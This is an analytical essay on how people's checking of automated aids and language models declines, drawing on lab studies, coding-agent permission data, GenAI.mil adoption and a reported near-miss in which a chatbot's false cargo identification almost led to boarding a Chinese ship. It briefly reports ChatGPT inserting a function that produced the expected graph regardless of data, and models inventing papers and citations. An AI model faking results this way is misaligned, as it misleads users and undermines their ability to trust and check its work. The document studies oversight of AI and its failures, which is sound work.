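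Checking can also fall when users change their permission settings. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Almost all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command.

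Once a user writes such a rule, they no longer see the requests it covers. Their checking therefore drops in a single step, even though the average across thousands of users may decline smoothly. On a brigade staff, the equivalent would be a setting that sends the summaries out automatically at nine. The officer would stop checking without any gradual loss of attention.

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a single command but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. The difference may reflect selective checking, because a bad plan can waste far more work than a typical command, but users may also reject a sound plan because they want something else. And since most commands are harmless, even a perfect checker would approve nearly all of them. The seeded test is more informative, because most testers in it approved a command they should have refused.

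### What regular users report

Long-term users of language models describe a less orderly process. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirty-six graduate students, all but one of whom used the models. Thirty-one said they checked output against something other than a language model. Twenty-two had stopped using the models for particular tasks because checking and fixing the output took too much effort. One of them no longer asked for research papers because the model kept inventing them and saved no time in finding real ones.

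Viana and colleagues describe a repeating cycle. A failure makes a person aware of a risk. The person adopts a precaution, then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk until the next failure. If that is right, checking would rise after people notice an error and fall until they notice another. None of the three curves would describe this pattern well, except during a long period without noticeable errors.

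One student who used the statistical language R went through such a cycle over about two years. At first the student had ChatGPT write most of the code. Then a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it, and the student discovered that ChatGPT had inserted a function that generated the expected result. After that and another failure, the student went back to documentation and programming forums, and used ChatGPT only when those did not help.

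These are self-reports from a single interview each, so people had to recall months of behaviour. The study by He and colleagues gives a reason for caution about such reports, because its participants rated their own habit of verifying language-model output at 5.31 out of 7 and then checked less as the session went on. A student can sincerely describe checking as routine and still do less of it when busy.

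Thirty-five of the thirty-six students reported that a model had made things up, so they were often reminded of its errors, while the officer went three months without a reminder. The students could also stop using a model for tasks it did badly, leaving the tasks it did well. This complicates any measure of checking over time, because a student who checks less on the remaining tasks may be responding sensibly to a lower error rate. The officer has to use the model for every kind of summary, so she can choose only what to check.

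### Losing the skill to check

The R student also lost some coding skills and forgot how to set up a data frame, R's basic table for storing data. Twenty of the thirty-six students interviewed raised a similar concern about declining mental abilities.

The student's loss of skill became obvious only when the model failed. To measure such a loss, researchers have to test people without the aid. In a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors who had worked with AI for a period found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before. The study measured unaided performance, so it does not show how carefully the doctors checked the AI's suggestions while using it.

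In their first life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues also tested students' manual skills before and after they had worked with an aid. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs did not get better at controlling the damaged system by hand, while the other groups did. But these students improved at diagnosing faults as much as students who had worked without an aid. Practice at checking diagnoses may have helped preserve that ability. A brigade therefore can't assume that checking and skill will decline together or at the same speed.

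### A measurement that would separate the curves

The driving trial and the coding-agent logs cover weeks or months, but they don't show which errors people would have missed. The seeded test of dangerous commands shows this, but only within a session. Telling the three curves apart would require data on missed errors over weeks or months of the same sort of work.

An army could sort the summaries into routine and serious ones, then log which sources each officer opens over six months. It would have to look at individual officers as well as the average. If ten officers each checked everything at first and then stopped completely, one every two weeks, their average would fall steadily although no officer's checking had declined gradually. An average that levelled off at 50 per cent could mean that half the officers checked everything and the rest checked nothing. The army would have to keep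 the records of officers who left in the analysis, in case the careless ones were more likely to leave. It should also have officers start using the model in different months, so that the effect of a busy exercise in March is not mistaken for an effect of experience.

An officer can open a source and still miss an error, so the army would also need to plant errors in the summaries, which can change how people check. One planted error a week would make at least one summary in twenty-five wrong, and an officer who kept finding errors would no longer see the model as almost always right.

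A better test would give each officer only one seeded error, as Anthropic did with its testers, and choose its timing and seriousness at random. Some officers would receive it in the first week and others after one, three or six months. It would always come first thing in the morning, so that tiredness during the day does not affect the result. Someone would have to be ready to remove the error before anyone acted on the summary.

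The army would need about eighty officers in each group it compared to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40 to 20 per cent at the usual statistical threshold. Testing two kinds of summary at four points in time would require eight groups, or about 640 officers, far more than a brigade staff has.

If checking declines steadily, officers would catch fewer errors of both kinds at each successive point. If it declines to a plateau, both catch rates would fall at first but be about the same at three months and at six. If officers become selective, they would miss more and more errors in routine summaries but still catch a wrong bridge weight limit about as often as in their first week.

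## Can training outlast experience?

The officer's course gave her a rule, and she followed it for several weeks. After the bridge error, the brigade could make the course longer, add a lecture on complacency, or let the model make mistakes in class so that students learn to catch them. Researchers have tried each of these with other automated aids. They tested most people within hours of the training, so their results are better evidence of whether a course changes checking than of how long the change lasts.

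### Practice and instructions

Longer practice has not helped much. Singh and others reported in 2001 that people still became complacent after up to an hour of practice in a flight simulation. Singh, Tiwari and Singh reported no benefit from sixty minutes of training on an automated system over thirty.

This is unsurprising if reliability breeds complacency. A second half-hour with a working aid makes a person better at the joystick, but also gives them more evidence that the gauges need little attention.

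*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a direct test of instructions with 144 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when a gauge had gone into the red or their aircraft had passed a marker, and told them which button to press. Six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. To check an announcement, they only had to look at another part of the same screen.

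Trainers told one group that it could check the announcements and a second group that it had to check them. They gave a third group the same order and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every announcement.

Students told that they must check followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong announcements, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 followed by students told that they could check. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either group. The "Verify" prompt had no effect, and none of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

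The officer's course resembled the second group's training, since it consisted mainly of a firm rule. Explaining how people go wrong helped more, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the first group. But the students who heard the explanation still followed more than four in ten of the wrong announcements, even though the session began right after the training. They may also have guessed what the experimenters were looking for, which would make the explanation seem more effective than it would be on the job.

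The briefing may have failed to reduce omissions because nothing reminded the students to use it. An announcement can prompt a student to check the gauges, but a student can notice a missing announcement only by watching them unprompted. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the experiment, reports the same split between the two kinds of error.

Skitka's collaborator Kathleen Mosier and other colleagues tested the briefing and the prompt on 48 professional pilots, who flew a simulator in crews of two. They reported in 2001 that neither had any effect. Twenty-four crews are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, these pilots had probably seen far more working automation than the students had, so a short briefing had more experience to counteract.

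### Adding a second person

Skitka's experiment also tested whether working with a partner would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and ninety-six worked in pairs. Earlier research had found that people often try harder when someone else is present, but also that they tend to put less effort into a shared task. In one experiment on spotting brief flashes on a screen, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

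The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals did. Had two people each missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events independently, both would have missed the same event only about one time in ten.

However, the second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, and only the first student could press the buttons. A second reader with nothing else to do might well catch more. Having a busy colleague initial each summary would be closer to the experiment, and the brigade should not expect much from that extra signature.

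### Letting the aid fail in class

The Berlin researchers who measured checking in the life-support simulation had earlier used it to test a different kind of training. Twenty-four people learned to work with the diagnostic aid, and the trainers told all of them that it could fail. During training, the aid gave one group two wrong diagnoses out of ten.

In the test that followed, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses checked more of the readings needed to confirm each new one than those who had not, though they still did not check everything. Both groups had heard the same warning, so the extra checking must have come from seeing the aid fail. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five of the 24 participants (21 per cent) accepted it, which is too few to show whether the training made anyone less likely to accept bad advice.

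When the aid reported no fault, these people looked at the system no more than the others did, so they had not become more watchful in general. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), therefore ran a companion experiment in which the aid missed faults during training instead of misdiagnosing them.

The results come from twenty-three engineering students. On the first day they practised finding faults by hand. On the second they trained for an hour with the aid, which detected all ten faults for one group but missed two for the other. The students had to write down every fault, and after each twenty-minute unit the experimenters told them how well they had detected the faults. Without this feedback, a student who overlooked a fault the aid had missed would have learned nothing from it. The hundred-minute test followed in the same session.

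The aid handled the first nine faults of the test correctly. In the quiet periods before these faults, students who had experienced missed alarms in training looked at about nineteen readings a minute, compared with fourteen for the rest. When the aid then missed a fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard that this could happen failed to respond in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen it happen in training.

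By the next missed alarm the difference had almost gone, with error rates of 22 and 18 per cent, because the students who had seen no failures in training had learned from the first one in the test. Experiencing failures in training may therefore mainly protect people against the first failure on the job, such as the one the officer met on the bridge.

Missed alarms in training did not make the students check diagnoses, though. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the necessary readings, and 74 per cent of the students accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end, with little difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues consider this partly desirable, because people who can tell an aid's weak functions from its strong ones can adjust their trust in each. But they conclude that training must include failures of every function. If the brigade's course showed only wrong weight limits, officers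 might open the engineers' reports more often but still never look for a report the model had left out.

People trained to handle one kind of failure can still be very vulnerable to another. In a later process-control experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or failed to detect them. In a three-hour test a week later, those who had trained with undetected faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had practised coping with missing warnings, which did little to prepare them for wrong diagnoses.

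### Fewer errors, but not none

Training helped in these experiments, but people still made errors after every kind of training. The briefing reduced students' commission errors, and failures of the aid during training increased their checking or helped them notice a missed alarm. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is literally right, but a commander could easily misread it as saying that training has no effect.

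A failure early in the work itself has a similar effect. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) combined the short and long runs of the experiment in which 88 students used the diagnostic aid. Only two of the 44 students who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44, a statistically significant difference. Manzey and colleagues concluded that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes.

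That is encouraging for courses that include failures, but a few weeks of correct summaries could offset the lesson. Suppose the officer saw two wrong summaries out of ten in class and took them as fair evidence about the model. By the earlier arithmetic, seventy correct ones in a row, or fourteen working days' worth, would still persuade her that routine checks were no longer worthwhile.

Judging a training method by comparing error rates from different experiments is also risky. Reichenbach and colleagues note that between 20 and 75 per cent of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis in their group's earlier studies, even though the task was much the same. Error rates of 21 per cent after one course and 74 per cent after another therefore don't show that the first course was three times as good. Only comparisons within each experiment can show what the training did.

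### Why a warning loses to a clean record

An instructor told the officer about the model's errors, but she saw its successes for herself. A long run of correct summaries should lower her estimate of the error rate somewhat, but experiments on risky choices suggest that people who learn by experience often act as if rare events were less likely than they are.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 or a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The officer faces a similar choice between the certain effort of a check and a small chance of a much larger loss.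 Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who pressed the buttons.

Part of this gap is sampling error. The students typically made only about fifteen presses, seven or eight per button. Someone who tries a one-in-ten risk seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. A student who never sees it can sensibly take the gamble without underweighting anything. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the outcomes people happened to see could explain the results, without any difference in how they weighed them. Larger samples generally shrink the gap, although some experiments still find one.

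A stricter test tells people the exact odds and then lets them see the outcomes. Someone who knows that a loss comes up one time in ten learns nothing about the odds from a lucky run, so the run gives them no good reason to change their behaviour. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez ran such a test in 2011. People who had both the stated odds and the experience chose much as people with experience alone did, as if they had stopped using the stated odds.

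One explanation is that people go by a few recent or memorable cases instead of the whole record. If a model gets one summary in a hundred wrong, there is about an 82 per cent chance that twenty in a row will all be correct. An officer who judged the model by its last twenty summaries would usually act as though it never erred, even if she had seen it err several times that year.

The order of warning and experience also matters. In *The Effect of Safe Experience on a Warning's Impact* (Greg Barron, Stephen Leider and Jennifer Stack, 2008), people made repeated choices that carried a rare risk. Some were warned before they began and others after a period of safe experience, and the later warning had less effect. The officer was warned at the better time, before she had used the model at all, whereas a refresher course in the third month would have to overcome her experience of three hundred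 uneventful summaries.

These experiments were games with small stakes, and the players did not have to explain their choices to a commander. The officer also had a better reason to rely on experience than people who knew the exact odds, because her instructor could not have known how often the model would err on her brigade's reports. The experiments make it plausible that her checking fell further than the evidence justified, but they cannot show how much further.

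### Did experience overwrite the lesson?

The officer's checking could decline after three hundred good summaries even if experience had not overwritten her training. Overwriting would mean that she no longer knew the rule or no longer believed that the model needed checking. But she might remember the lesson and still believe it, yet have stopped acting on it. Or the course might never have affected her behaviour, and she might have opened every source in her first week simply because the model was new to her.

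There is good evidence that some training never changes behaviour. The students whom Skitka's trainers ordered to check did no better than those told that checking was optional. They had not had months of reliable output from the aid, so experience could not have weakened their training. If a brigade gave its officers the same order and first looked at their checking after three months, it could easily blame experience for poor checking when the training had not worked on the first day.

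People can also keep the right belief and fail to act on it. In another of Skitka's experiments, forty students worked with an aid whose announcements were correct 94 per cent of the time. Afterwards they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent on average, and all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. Yet they had followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong announcements.

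Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer. This may not show that the belief reduced errors, because students answered the questions after the session, and those who had caught several wrong instructions would naturally remember more of them.

People can also keep checking an aid as their trust in it grows. In the Berlin experiment with an early failure, students' trust recovered, but their checking did not fall significantly over the two hours.

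The process-control experiment with a week's delay came closest to showing overwriting. The three kinds of training had left people with different levels of trust, and those differences disappeared during the test. New experience seems to have displaced the old, but everyone in the test saw the same failures as well as the same successes, so the groups might have converged because they had all now seen the aid go wrong. The result is also about trust, which doesn't reliably predict how much people check.

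Research on animal learning gives some reason to doubt that the lesson disappears. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at a signal once food no longer followed it, but the response returned after a rest without further training, so they had not lost what they had learned. The comparison is loose because following a rule about sources is much more deliberate than salivating. Still, the officer would probably start opening sources again on the morning after the bridge, and she would not need to retake the course.

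Repeating the course would make sense if she had forgotten the lesson, but if she remembers it, the brigade should find out why she does not act on it.

### What a follow-up over months would have to show

None of these experiments left more than a week between training and test. Skitka's students practiced for five minutes and then began the test. The students who trained with missed alarms took their test the same day, and those who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of their work saw the last one within about two hours.

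A longer study would have to test officers soon after the course and again months later, and compare them with officers who had not taken it. Suppose that in the first week trained officers catch 80 per cent of seeded errors and untrained officers catch 50. If the figures six months later are 60 and 30, both groups are catching far fewer errors, but the trained officers are still 30 percentage points ahead. If the figures are 35 and 30, the benefit of the course has almost gone. A brigade that tested only its trained officers would see a decline in both cases and might scrap a course that was still working.

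Even if the benefit vanished, experience with the model might not be the cause, because people forget what they learn in courses anyway. The study would therefore need some officers who took the course and then spent six months in a post without the model. If they catch 80 per cent of errors when they start using it, forgetting does not explain the loss, and working with the model probably does. If they catch only 35 per cent, forgetting could explain the whole loss.

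A brigade would learn most by comparing officers who had only heard the rule with officers who had also caught wrong and incomplete summaries in class. The Berlin experiments showed a benefit from failures in training only within hours. The seeded error would have to be the first error each officer met on the job, because an earlier one could teach the same lesson to those who had only heard the rule.

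To find out whether the officers still remembered the lesson but had stopped applying it, researchers could ask each one, after the seeded error, what the rule was and how often she thought the model erred. Asking earlier might remind her to check. They could then give half of the officers who had missed the error a one-sentence reminder of the rule, and the other half a full repeat of the course. If the reminder restored checking as well as the course did, the officers had probably remembered the lesson all along.

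## Do the findings hold for language models in staff work?

The US military now offers a language model to everyone on its staffs. Its platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. At the end of August 2026, the platform added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Most research on complacency has studied people using gauges, alarms and diagnostic aids, which fail in different ways from a model that writes paragraphs. Some of the findings should still hold for staff work, but others depend on features that a language model lacks.

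### Three million possible users

GenAI.mil had more than one million unique users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports that the count had passed 1.7 million by 31 August, out of more than three million personnel. The Pentagon's top AI officer later gave a figure of more than two million users in one week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The August count includes everyone who had ever used the platform, so if both figures are right, at least 300,000 people joined in under a month.

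Perhaps few of these people have daily experience like the officer's. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* gives an earlier count of 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts within five months. Even a hundred million prompts would average only about seventy-seven a person, or three or four a week. Some staff must use the platform far more, and findings about long experience would apply mainly to them.

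BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that users have praised the platform for writing memos, slides and award packages. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials boasting of using the platform to write reports to Congress. A January memorandum made the platform mandatory for the Navy's AI work on sensitive unclassified information and set 30 April as the deadline for commands to move to it.

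Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports a more ambitious use, in which nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps produced a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Under the old method, whoever wrote a part of the order had to read the material behind it, whereas nine people with a model could produce the same pages without reading most of it. They may have read it all anyway, but the time they saved doesn't show whether they did.

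Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat, so a real officer summarising wartime reports of minefields would probably use a different system on a classified network. One such system may be Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. According to a War on the Rocks article on military headquarters, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. Nobody could read the underlying reports that fast, so any check has to come after the system has produced the options.

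### A gauge, a diagnosis and a paragraph

The table compares a language model with two of the aids that researchers have studied in the laboratory.

| | Engine monitor in the flight simulation | Diagnostic aid in the life-support simulation | Language model in staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a failure | A pointer off centre for up to ten seconds | Readings that contradict the diagnosis | Often none in the text itself |
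| Raw data | On the same screen | A click away | In other documents, perhaps on another system |
| Cost of a check | A glance | A few clicks | Ten minutes, in the officer's case |
| When the truth arrives | Never, if the person misses the fault | Soon, because the alarm stays on after a wrong repair | Days or months later, or never |
| Reliability | Constant, or switching every ten minutes | Eighteen correct diagnoses, then a wrong one | Differs with the task, the input and the model |

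The first row is the biggest difference. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models present invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones. A model can also add citations, which make an answer look checked. They mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that did not exist. Anyone could have looked up the cases, but the citations apparently made checking seem unnecessary.

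According to BGR, Gemini on GenAI.mil ties its answers to search results to prevent such inventions. This should reduce errors, and it lets the user check the sources. But a user who never opens a source has only the model's account of it, as the officer did with the engineers' report.

Ibrahim and colleagues also note that a model's output can be partly correct, which complicates spot checks. If one of a summary's twenty statements is wrong and the officer checks one at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the wrong one. Otherwise, she will count the faulty summary as another success. A participant could misread an off-centre pointer, but could not miss the fault by checking the wrong part of the gauge.

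People who skip checks are harder to call complacent when each check takes longer. If a glance at the gauges takes two seconds, the officer's ten-minute check takes three hundred times as long. By the earlier rule, the error rate that justifies the check is also three hundred times higher, provided that an error does the same harm and the check is equally likely to catch it. A rate of checking that would look careless at a console may therefore be sensible in an office. Greater harm from errors can reverse this conclusion, since a missed fault in the simulation harmed nobody, while a wrong weight limit can put tanks on a weak bridge.

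Some staff questions have no answer to check against. An officer can check in the engineers' report whether a bridge can carry thirty tonnes, but no document can confirm that an attack from the north is better than one from the east. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that earlier research mostly concerned tasks with clear standards, where a researcher could say that the machine was wrong. An officer who receives advice on a plan can verify the facts and the arithmetic but has to judge the rest, and researchers would struggle to define a normative checking rate for that judgment.

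The flight simulation is the closer match to staff work in how soon people learn of an error, because an officer never learns that a summary was wrong if it causes no visible trouble. Findings about how people recover after an aid's failure may not apply in an office where most failures go unnoticed.

GenAI.mil offers a quicker check because officers can use more than one model. The Air Force Personnel Center's page mentions the chance to get a second and third opinion, and an officer could have Grok compare ChatGPT's summary with the engineers' report in less than a minute. This would be useful if Grok had the report and tended to make different mistakes from ChatGPT. But if someone had left the minefield report out of the file, both models would omit it, and their agreement might make the officer less likely to look for it herself.

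### Does uneven reliability protect checking?

Language models do some staff tasks much better than others. In the flight simulation, people kept watching an aid when its reliability varied, so a model's uneven performance might also keep officers alert. But it might not, because users rarely learn which outputs were wrong, and wrong text looks much like correct text.

In its worse ten-minute periods, the laboratory aid missed seven of sixteen faults, and anyone who looked at the gauges could see those misses. The officer can see most of her model's errors only by opening the sources, so the less she checks, the less she notices that its reliability varies.

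Suppose the model's ordinary summaries are nearly perfect, but it gets one vehicle load table in five wrong, and the officer handles one load table a day. If wrong tables were obvious, she would notice one about every five working days. Suppose instead that she has to check for them, and a check catches four wrong tables in five. If she checks every table, she will catch her first wrong one after about six working days on average. If she checks only one table in ten, it will take about sixty-two working days, or three months, and by then she may have come to trust the tables as much as the summaries.

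Uneven reliability can therefore help keep officers checking, but it does little to make them start again once they have stopped. An officer who meets the model's weak tasks in her first week, when she still opens everything, has a good chance of learning which they are. If her first load table comes in the third month, when she may have stopped checking, she probably won't find out that the model handles load tables badly.

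In other staff tasks, a model's errors come to light without any checking. Another article in War on the Rocks, by a former White House and Pentagon staff officer, divides staff work into five steps: the initial requirement, assignment, analysis, the finished product and implementation. If a model assigns a task to the wrong office, that office will probably object, but a weak assumption in the analysis can pass into a finished briefing without anyone objecting. The writer considers analysis the riskiest step to automate, and expects AI to consistently outperform people at assigning work.

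An officer may see a language model do well at tasks where she gets clear feedback, then trust it equally at tasks where she gets none. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an "illusion of universal competence", in which a general-purpose model's range hides its weaknesses in particular areas. A gauge monitor does only one job, so its good record can't mislead people about its performance at another.

People seem to adapt when they notice errors, as the graduate students did when they stopped using the models for certain tasks. That supports the first prediction for errors users can see, but gives little reason to expect users to be protected when the unevenness is hidden.

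### A recommended plan and a false alarm

Older studies of pilots resemble staff work more than the gauge experiments do, because the aid gave advice or a warning and the pilot had to decide what to do. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy (1994) studied computer tools for changing a flight's route. Pilots who received a recommended plan explored fewer alternatives.

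That makes a poor recommendation harder to catch even if every fact in it is correct. The distances, fuel figures and wind speeds given for a route around a storm can all be accurate, and the route can still be worse than one the pilot never considered. If the model recommends a supply route to the officer, she can check its road report to see whether that road is open, but this won't show her whether another is safer. She has to work out the alternative herself, which the recommendation was supposed to save her from doing.

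Exploring less can be reasonable if the plans are good. War on the Rocks reported that at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system took less than a minute to produce plans that evaluators rated 97 per cent viable, while human planners took about nineteen minutes and reached 48 per cent. If those figures held in service, a staff that accepted every machine plan would do far better than one that ignored them all.

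The findings probably would not hold for language models in staff work. The trial lasted two weeks, and a single vendor had cleaned up the data before its software received the problem. Experienced operators also had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. The trial compared the quality of machine and human plans, so it did not measure how often planners accept a bad plan from the machine, which a commander would need to know to assess complacency.

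Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested how professional pilots responded to a false engine-fire warning from an automated system during a simulated flight. Other indications did not confirm the fire, but every pilot who received the warning acted on it. Afterwards, 67 per cent recalled at least one confirming cue that had not been there.

Acting on the warning may have been defensible, since a real engine fire can be much more dangerous than shutting down a healthy engine. But that doesn't explain why so many pilots remembered evidence that did not exist. The students in the life-support simulation who reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low made a similar mistake. In both cases, the evidence people reported matched the machine's conclusion more closely than the actual evidence did.

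These false memories give a brigade reason to distrust surveys that ask staff about their checking. If asked why she forwarded the bridge summary, the officer might sincerely remember that the engineers' report had called the bridge safe, even though she never opened the report.

The comparison with a language model has limits. Pilots must act on an engine-fire warning within seconds or minutes, and they train to do so, while the officer usually has all morning to deal with a summary. The pilots also had their other instruments in front of them, so checking was easier for them than for her. If they still acted without confirming the warning, easy access to the raw data does not guarantee a check.

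### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied similar behaviour with an AI assistant in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people each answered about seven reasoning puzzles, adapted from a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

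Shaw and Nave let some participants consult an AI assistant, and used hidden instructions to make it right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it answered correctly, and 15 points less accurate when it answered incorrectly. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the assistant's answer with little scrutiny.

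The fall of 15 points is a better guide to the harm than another figure from the same research, because it comes from a comparison with people who had no assistant. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, reports that when the assistant was wrong, users followed it about three quarters of the time. But many people get these puzzles wrong on their own, so some of those users would have answered wrongly anyway.

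Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. In staff work, a commander may ask the officer how sure she is of a summary. If the model raises her confidence whether or not it is right, her answer will not help the commander decide which summaries to recheck.

Gupta adds that a thirty-second limit roughly tripled the odds that users would follow a wrong answer instead of overriding it. The share of wrong answers followed rises by less than the odds do. If the odds tripled for someone who follows wrong advice three times in four, from three to one to nine to one, that person would follow it nine times in ten. This fits the argument that time pressure causes some of what people call complacency. Agent Network can produce options in seconds, which could put a staff under similar pressure.

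Uneven reliability did not fully protect people in these experiments. Participants often followed the assistant even on puzzles where it was very unreliable, as the second prediction would suggest. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and gave feedback on each puzzle. Performance generally improved, but the assistant's wrong answers still made people less accurate. Hidden errors are therefore probably only part of the problem, although seven puzzles gave people little time to learn from the feedback.

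Reasoning puzzles also differ from staff work. A participant had to solve the puzzle to check the assistant, whereas the officer can open a report and compare two numbers. The participants were ordinary AI users with no professional duty to check, and professionals may be more careful. However, the pilots who acted on the false fire warning were professionals too, so a brigade should not count on its officers being more careful.

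Neither the Wharton experiments nor the pilot studies can show that experience with an aid weakens checking, because they cover only a single encounter. People who follow wrong advice in that encounter might have done the same on their first day with the aid. A participant who follows the assistant on the first puzzle has not yet formed a habit of checking it.

People often accept wrong advice that they could have caught, and this is the laboratory finding that transfers most convincingly to language models. It has appeared with diagnostic aids, in a simulated command post, in cockpits and now with an AI assistant. It is plausible that months of correct output make this worse on a military staff, but these experiments did not test that.

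### The report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a near miss that began with a chatbot. According to the article, an intelligence report that circulated through the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.

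The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. In their account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

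Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The operation did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

Many outlets have repeated the story, but they rely on CNN, so they don't independently confirm it. Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The sources may be right, and four people familiar with the event are stronger evidence than one, but no public document yet supports their account.

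The retellings also differ on who combined the source material, which affects how hard the error was to catch. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed it that mixture. If the analyst supplied the material, the evidence was already at hand and a check might have taken minutes, but if the chatbot gathered it, the analyst would first have had to find out what it had used.

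CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil. TechRadar adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew of the error before sending it.

These accounts do not show that earlier correct output had made anyone check less. They omit how long the analyst had used the chatbot, how often it had been right, and whether the analyst had once checked its answers more carefully. Calling this a case of complacency from reliability would repeat the old mistake of inferring a state of mind from a bad outcome.

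Some of the sources offered other explanations. Senior intelligence officials said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. This supports the organisational view. Several sources said that younger analysts were used to the tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. That might reflect long experience with chatbots, but young analysts could equally arrive with more trust or have had less practice in weighing evidence. One source also said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, so at least some officials already knew that the tools were unreliable.

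### How a finished format hides the need for a check

The case is better evidence about the report's readers than about the analyst, who knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Later readers received a report in the standard format, which Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes as one that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They apparently did not learn of the chatbot's role until shortly before the boarding.

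A report in the standard format used to be a fair, though imperfect, sign that an analyst had worked through the evidence. Writing a full report by hand meant organising the evidence and explaining how it supported the conclusion, and the analyst might notice a gap. A model can produce the same headings and tone in seconds, from a conclusion that nobody has checked. Readers can then no longer infer much from the format about the effort behind a report, but they may not know this.

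Suppose analysts' own reports misidentify a cargo once in two hundred cases, and unchecked chatbot answers do so once in twenty. If one report in ten now contains an unchecked chatbot answer, the overall error rate rises from 0.5 to 0.95 per cent, and more than half of the wrong reports come from the tenth with chatbot answers. A reader who knew which reports those were could check them more closely, but because all the reports share a format, they look equally sound.

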